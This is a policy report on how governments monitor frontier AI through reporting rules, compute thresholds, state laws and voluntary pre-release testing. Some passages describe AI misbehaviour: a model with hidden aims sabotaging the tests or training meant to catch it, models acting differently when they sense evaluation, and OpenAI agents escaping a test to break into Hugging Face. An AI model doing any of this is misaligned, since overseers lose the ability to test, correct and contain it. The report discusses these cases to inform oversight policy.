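# How governments can keep track of frontier AI development without mandatory reporting

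## What a government needs to know about frontier AI

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models with abilities at or near the highest level reached so far. A few companies build them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini) in the United States. The strongest models can write software, find flaws in other people's software and do parts of scientific research. Governments follow them closely because some of these abilities could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network.

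From 2023 to January 2025, the United States required developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters. Some other jurisdictions have narrower requirements. California's SB 53, for example, makes developers submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, but it does not require them to submit the test data behind those summaries (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The federal government now depends on what companies volunteer, what outsiders can measure and what insiders reveal for most of what it might want to know.

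### From chips to release

A developer begins by buying or renting AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The chips go into a data center, a building with enough power and cooling to run them together. The developer then uses them for a training run, the computation in which the model learns from data. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The lapsed American rule applied to runs of 10^26 operations or more.

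Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research for policymakers. In post-training, they refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. They alternate between post-training and testing until the model does what they want. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

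A finished model can go to two kinds of user. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model that it has not released. Release puts the model in front of customers, through an app or paid access, or as an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The order is looser than this makes it sound. Anthropic's staff widely used a model called Mythos "during the later stages of its development", a disclosure that Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

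| Stage | Evidence that first appears here |
| --- | --- |
| Buying chips | Sales figures, export licenses, shipping and financial records |
| Building the data center | Satellite images, building permits, power connections |
| Training run | Start dates, operation counts and expected abilities, all held by the company |
| Testing | Test results, for the company and any outside testers it lets in |
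| Internal deployment | Usage logs, staff who know what the model does, whatever the company chooses to publish |
| Release | System cards (the developer's own report on a model), public benchmarks, users' complaints, press coverage, most government contracts |

The middle rows are the hardest for a government to track. Chips and buildings are physical and leave traces, and once a model is released, users, researchers, journalists and competitors examine it. Between those stages, nearly everything worth knowing is inside one company, and Kwon and Casper observe that outsiders learn it only when the company chooses to disclose it.

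### Means, ability and internal use

An official asking about frontier AI may want to know who has the means to train a frontier model, what a given model can do, or how its developer is already using it. The answers come from different sources, and a good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered.

Outsiders can learn the most about who has the means to develop frontier AI, because training takes so much money and hardware that few can attempt it. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, and that a handful of factories make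 virtually all the best chips.

A model's abilities are harder to determine than the resources behind it, because they can't be inferred from those resources and have to be tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from making models bigger. Even the companies' own measures are incomplete. Pretraining loss, for example, measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but warns that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

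Testing a model does not show how its developer uses it. Two developers could have equally capable models, but one might let its model suggest code to engineers while the other lets its model start training runs overnight. Kwon and Casper write that companies often remove safeguards for their own staff and run "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code or call on other AI systems, which chatbots for outside customers cannot do.

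Governments can't wait for a model's release before asking about any of this, as a regulator reasonably could with many products. The clearest case is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a company trains a model that can design and run experiments. The company has every reason to use it immediately to develop the next model, which then arrives sooner, is better at research and is used to develop the one after that. The company may not have released anything yet, so there are no users to complain and no benchmark results to consult, and by the time a product appears, the government has missed the process that produced it. This has begun to happen. AI agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to company figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

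Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, describe how a model with hidden aims could influence the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to detect those aims. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. A government that learns of a dangerous model late may therefore have fewer options than one that learns early. This holds even if such models are unlikely, and how likely they are is disputed.

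### Which government is asking

The government of a country where developers are based has the most ways to find out. It can pass laws, issue subpoenas, and make testing a condition of buying the product. Companies also treat it as a natural confidant. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised to share details too sensitive for the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", a promise examined by Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

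A government with no domestic developers sees a new model at about the same time as its citizens do, unless a company or an ally gives it earlier access. It can still test models that are on sale, but it also has to worry about whether it will get a model at all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, describes the dilemma for the producing state, which has grounds to restrict a model that can, for example, find software flaws without human help, even though its allies' cyber defenders need that ability. An ally therefore wants to know the producing government's plans as well as the developer's, and the paper urges producing states to publish their criteria for restrictions.

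A government tracking AI development in a rival country can learn little by asking, because the rival's companies have no obligation to answer and the rival government may want to mislead. The watching government has to rely on evidence that is hard to hide, such as satellite images, power infrastructure and chip supply records, together with published research and secret intelligence. Some of the hardware may be in military data centers closed to foreigners. The United States both hosts most of the leading developers and watches China, and a source that is useful for one of these roles can be useless for the other.

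### Coverage, timeliness and gaming

Three tests help in judging any source of information about AI development.

Coverage is the share of relevant developers, training runs and abilities that a source reveals. A company's report can describe every model it has released and still leave out its best model, if the company keeps that one for itself. A government that relies only on the report will then underestimate what the company's AI can do.

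Timeliness is how long before or after an event the government learns about it from a source. Earlier information leaves more time to act. A new data center can be visible long before any model is trained in it, while a public benchmark score usually comes after the model's release.

Gaming a source means changing what it shows without changing what it is supposed to measure. A car dealer who winds back an odometer lowers the mileage shown but doesn't reduce the wear on the engine. Developers can tune a model to a well-known test, or split a purchase of chips among several buyers. Some models also recognize that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

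Information that meets one criterion often fails another. Satellite images are available early and are difficult to fake, but they show almost nothing about what a model can do. A thorough test of an unreleased model shows a great deal, but only about one model from one company that agreed to the test.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that AI kept surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information, and that surprised governments make hurried, imprecise laws. It proposed standing teams of public servants to follow research, benchmarks and deployed systems, and to watch where large amounts of computing power were in use as an early warning. It added in a footnote that governments should learn no more about a company's products than an ordinary customer could. Monitoring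 within that limit needs no reporting law, but it cannot cover models that companies have not released to customers.

Later proposals ask for more information from inside companies. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want developers to tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, test results, dangerous capabilities and near misses. They expect this to make everyone more aware of risks, push developers toward safer habits and let policymakers see what they are regulating. They compare it to aviation, where regulators can inspect a new aircraft technology in depth. Their scheme could be voluntary or compulsory. Belfield, who considers what companies could share before training starts, points out that the length of a run, the number of operations, the size of the dataset and the capability the company expects should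 be consistent with one another, so figures that don't fit are a reason to ask more questions.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the strongest position, arguing that reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware should be mandatory. Otherwise, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Barnett's premise is that governments may one day want to halt or slow AI development and should keep that option open. Barnett concedes that monitoring on this scale is less useful to a government that accepts lower assurance.

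The first objection companies can raise to mandatory reporting is its cost. This objection is weak for basic facts, because a developer already knows when, where and on how many chips it will train, and Belfield estimates that writing this down costs a small fraction of the run. The objection is stronger for testing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power, and they suggest new scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A company that spends billions a quarter can absorb that expense, but a small developer under the same rule might not be able to.

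Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because the information most useful to a government is often also the most useful to competitors. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Confidential reporting to government is the usual answer, and a fair one, but it works only if the agency can keep the information secret and has staff who understand it. Kolt and colleagues list both among the capacities governments still have to build. They also warn that a company required to hand over its test results may test less if it fears a lawsuit over them, and they propose legal protection for what developers report.

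A rule that uses training operations to decide who must report is simple to state but goes out of date quickly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed that threshold. Anthropic now proposes 10^25. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, the tenfold cut would keep the threshold current for between seven months and a little over two years. This is a good argument against a fixed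 number and for looking at abilities and internal use as well, which McCandlish also recommends, but it doesn't justify dropping reporting altogether.

Several of these objections apply to voluntary reporting too. Secrets can also leak from files that a company shares voluntarily. A legal duty also covers developers that would rather say nothing, and gives some protection to those that would report if they knew their competitors had to. Pistillo and colleagues found that, without such a duty, companies report only sporadically on how they are handing research over to AI, and each uses its own measures, so officials cannot compare the disclosures even after reading all of them.

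## The American reporting rule and what ended with it

The United States legally required some AI developers to report to the government for just under fifteen months, but the requirement never became the standing system its designers planned. President Joe Biden created it on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health.

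Companies had to report what they were training or planning to train and how they protected that work from intruders. They also had to report who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior. Until the government wrote its own guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, tools for influencing events, and a model's ability to copy itself. But companies did not have to run these tests, so a developer that had never looked for a dangerous capability had no results to report.

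Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster (a set of chips networked to work together) also had to report its location and total computing power. The order set temporary thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own: 10^26 operations for training a model (10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA) and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. It told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those reports would have covered some developers in rival countries, whom a domestic reporting duty could not cover.

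### One survey and a draft rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the order by sending a mandatory survey, on January 26, 2024, to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. BIS later called this a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The authority for the survey came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the national defense. The act keeps survey answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defense, so outsiders can't judge how much the government learned.

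In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reporting in a draft rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The draft covered any American company or person conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planning to do either within six months. They would email BIS their plans for the next six months on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with questions about training, security, weights and red-team results. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to deal with follow-up questions. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

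The government would have learned about a model long before it existed if the developer sent notice in April of a run planned for October. The schedule worked less well for training decided on at short notice. If a developer had decided to start a run on April 20 and finished it a month later, BIS would have heard about it on July 15. Had BIS sent questions the next day, the answers would have been due in mid-August, almost three months after training ended. Few large pre-training runs would have been reported this late, because they take months to prepare, but a further round of reinforcement learning on an existing model is easier to start at short notice.

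BIS estimated that the survey behind the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 had to report, that comes to about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Even if the estimate was ten times too low, the cost would be trivial for a company that can afford a training run above the thresholds. BIS was writing a rule for the next generation of models. After surveying the industry earlier that year, it wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Its estimate also allowed for the possibility that no company exceeded the thresholds yet.

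The Defense Production Act also limited the reasons BIS could give. BIS argued that military suppliers were building AI into aircraft, sensors and cyber defenses, so the government had to know who could make the models and whether they were reliable and secure. To justify questions about biological weapons, it argued that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used the models. I find nothing absurd in this reasoning, but

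 it left a general safety duty resting on a defense statute and a presidential order, which a later President could withdraw without asking Congress.

President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). BIS never finalized its draft rule, so the quarterly reports never began. A June 2026 order on advanced models relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

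### The thresholds in chips and days

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when Biden signed the order, can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second therefore needs about 100,000 of them. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a large run might use 40% of that maximum, or 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, the cluster reaches the other threshold in about a month:

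10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

However, neither threshold specified a numerical precision, and chips work faster with shorter, less exact numbers. According to Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, older Nvidia chips are usually about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. If speed is measured at 8 bits, 50,000 H100s would be enough to trigger the duty to report a cluster.

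BIS also changed what counted as one cluster. Biden's order counted only machines in a single data center, so a company could have put 60,000 H100s in each of two data centers and reported neither, if performance was measured at 16-bit precision. The draft dropped the single-data-center condition. It also narrowed the definition by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

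### Frontier models below the line

Most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan writes that many used "considerably less". The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. Even if the rule had survived, Anthropic would not have had to report the training runs for most of these models.

Kaplan notes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that pre-training for the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the company's statement, he considered a figure four times lower, which would put the models below the reporting threshold instead of above it. A government relying on such estimates could not have told which models the rule covered.

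Nesov guesses that the pre-training run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the threshold. But better algorithms and data keep lowering the computing needed for a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later, which the 100,000-chip cluster could finish in 19 hours.

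*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, ranging from just under threefold to about fourfold a year, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more. The table shows how each rate would reduce the number of operations needed to reproduce a result that first took 10^26.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | H100s for a 29-day run after two years |
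| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6,300 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1,000 |

These rates may overstate the gains for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. Leading companies also keep many of their techniques secret, so small developers may not know them. Still, every run in the table uses at least 10^24 operations, which is much closer to the large end of Davidson's example, so these factors probably slow the decline without stopping it.

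How much the decline matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the government wants to follow the leading companies, a fixed threshold works as long as their biggest runs keep growing. If it wants to know about every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as fast as the amount of computing needed to train one. At sixfold a year, the threshold would be below 10^23 operations after four years, and about 80 H100s could finish a run of that size in a month. An agency would then be collecting reports from universities and small start-ups, and most of those reports would be of no interest.

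Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. BIS seems to have expected them to rise, though, since it wrote in the Federal Register that updates might limit how many more companies came under the rule.

### What the cluster duty would still have caught

The duty to report clusters would have stayed useful for longer. A developer may need less computing power for each model, but the leading companies keep buying more to run more experiments, train larger models and serve customers. The government would have learned from reports on new clusters who had the means to train a frontier model, and where, even if every model trained there stayed below 10^26 operations.

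A notice about a cluster might also have brought in information about models, because under the draft it led to the same questions as a notice about a training run, including questions about planned training and red-team results. The draft defined a dual-use foundation model by its size and abilities, with no minimum number of training operations. Read literally, the draft would have required a company that acquired a large cluster to answer questions about its smaller models too. The company's lawyers could have objected, because BIS wrote elsewhere in the draft that it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions.

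Rented computing power would have been a bigger problem. The duty to report a cluster fell on whoever acquired, developed or came into possession of it, but developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies. If only the cloud company had to report, BIS would have learned about the machines but not about the developer's models.

BIS would also have had more and more clusters to sort through. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, enough for 200 clusters at the threshold. Many of those chips run finished models for customers. A developer with 2,800 H100s could repeat a two-year-old frontier result in a month at Ho and colleagues' rate, but would have had nothing to report under either duty.

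### The legal powers that remain

Trump's orders left the Defense Production Act in place. As BIS quoted it in the Federal Register, the act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. An older executive order delegates this power to the Commerce Department, so the department could send AI companies another mandatory survey without reviving Biden's order. Congress must renew the power periodically. The version in force in 2024 ran only to September 30, 2025, so any new survey would depend on a later extension. Willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for companies of this size, but it can also mean a year in prison.

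The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has more recently used its own powers to seek information from AI developers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). A subpoena can obtain documents that no company would volunteer. But the FTC is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, so it tends to act after something has gone wrong, and it seeks information about the companies under investigation rather than the whole industry.

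Regular reporting now goes mainly to other governments.

| Law | In force from | What companies must report | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally each quarter; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another public safety agency |
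| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Notice of models above 10^25 operations; serious incidents; technical documents on request | The European Commission's AI Office |

California's SB 53 kept the federal threshold. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The law closes one loophole by adding the operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to those of the original run, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). BIS's draft counted those stages as training but did not say whether developers had to add them together.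 Kaplan's figures still pose a problem for the California law, which requires a public report for each new frontier model but doesn't count a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as one, however capable it is.

The incident rule also failed to cover an important case. When OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law is aimed at much larger harms. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A government would hardly need a mandatory report to learn of an incident close to that scale.

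California may yet widen both rules. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company. Nesov's revised guess suggests this will be hard for any threshold based on operations. In November 2026 the state also published recommendations that would need new law, including wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

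Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI. The federal government may contest such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025).

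Federal officials do not automatically see what the states collect. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to. The California Legislature also exempted those reports and the internal-use summaries from public records requests, so federal officials who want them have to ask California, which can refuse.

The European Union gets the earliest notice. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the 10^25 threshold, which can be before training ends. The Commission may therefore learn of a training run that an American company has no duty to report to the US government. But the EU requirement applies to companies that put models on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own staff may not have to notify anyone.

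## Government testing before release: the American framework of 2026

Without a reporting law, the federal government's surest way to learn about a model before the public does is to ask the developer for it. Officials have been asking since 2023, and most of the leading American companies have agreed. The requests became much more forceful in the summer of 2026.

### How a voluntary test works

In the United States, a test begins with an agreement between the developer and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Competitors would value access to the model, so the two sides have to settle who may use it and what those people may disclose afterwards. CAISI's agreements allow for tests before release, further assessment after it and other research, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected*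 (2026).

The developer then gives the testers access to the model, and they usually want more access than paying customers get. Developers surround their models with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. A tester who can't get past the classifiers is testing them rather than the model. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, examined Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it turned off key classifiers and gave the models internet access, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

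The testers give the model tasks that resemble the harm they worry about. In cybersecurity, they might give it a program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and write code to exploit it. One failure proves little, because the model may succeed on the tenth try, or with better tools or more computing time. A careful tester varies all of these to find the best the model can do. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can take weeks.

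Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. The developer can fix a problem, add a safeguard, restrict the model to selected customers or release it as planned. Under a purely voluntary agreement, the developer makes that decision, even if the testers are alarmed. The government learns that one model exists and gets an estimate of what it can do.

### From promises to agreements

The first arrangement was much looser. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden White House that they would test their products internally and externally before release and share information about risks. Eight more joined that September (Akin Gump, *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces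 New AI Actions*, 2024). A company could keep the promise about external testing by hiring a private firm, without ever showing the government its model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for government testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with CAISI, the government's testing center, in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The government has therefore tested at least some companies' models before release, but the total doesn't show how many models it missed.

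### The order of June 2

The administration's interest grew after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The White House then retreated, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 that would have given the government access to new models for 90 days. He dropped it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI czar, according to a Politico report cited in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

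Some officials wanted the tests to be mandatory. Sacks got the window cut to 30 days and kept participation voluntary, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Trump signed the resulting order on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and defending computers. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

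Agencies had to design a voluntary framework around that decision. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first outside organizations get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

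Companies liked the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

### Two interrupted launches

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, but the Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes this measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because an online service can't easily tell which of its users are foreign. It restored them on July 1, after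 19 days.

The warning had come at least partly from Amazon, which had raised concerns about safety at Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and that they had assured the company it was safe, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Cato adds that the government based its case for the controls on verbal evidence and reported no expert evaluation. If both accounts are right, the tests didn't protect the company or guide the government's decision. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, so outsiders had trouble telling whether the controls were a security measure or a political one.

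Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that the company accepted the arrangement for now but did not want such vetting to become permanent. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the restricted phase lasted two weeks. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with approved access in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them.

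Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models early, a choice developers had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases.

### A rulebook nobody can read

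The administration finished the framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Executives discussed it at the White House on August 4. The public has had to rely on what people familiar with those discussions told reporters.

The framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Officials asked for versions as close to launch as possible rather than checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. Various officials run the review instead of a single agency. Nolan adds that submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that the developer's employees reportedly have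 limited access to them in the meantime.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

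Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass or fail them. But that risk doesn't justify hiding how long a review can last or who chooses the trusted partners. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

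Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The center gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more money.

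### The September accord

On September 29 Trump signed a two-page accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

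The monitoring should start during training, well before the 30-day window opens. But the audit reports go to company directors, and the published terms don't give the government access to them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were complying, ABC News reported.

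| Arrangement | Companies | What they offer | What the government learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments of 2023 | 16 by July 2024 | Internal and external tests before release | General information about risks |
| CAISI agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024; Google, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026 | Models for government tests before and after release | Results of its own tests |
| Framework of August 2026 | Most likely Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Covered models, for up to 30 days before partners get them | Results of classified hacking tests |
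| Accord of September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | No regular reports specified |

Rugaber and colleagues note that companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, as skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". The accord could still be useful if it produces audit reports that would not otherwise exist, which a later law or subpoena could then require companies to hand over. The signers also agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

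### Which models the government sees

In one respect the August framework is better than the reporting rule that Trump revoked, because it selects models by what they can do. A model trained with too few operations to meet the old threshold can qualify under the new framework if it is excellent at hacking.

Hacking is the only dangerous capability that the June order tells agencies to measure. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen, or do AI research on its own, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The strongest models tend to be good at all of these, so the gap may be small at first. The gap matters more for specialized models, such as one trained mainly on biological data. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general.

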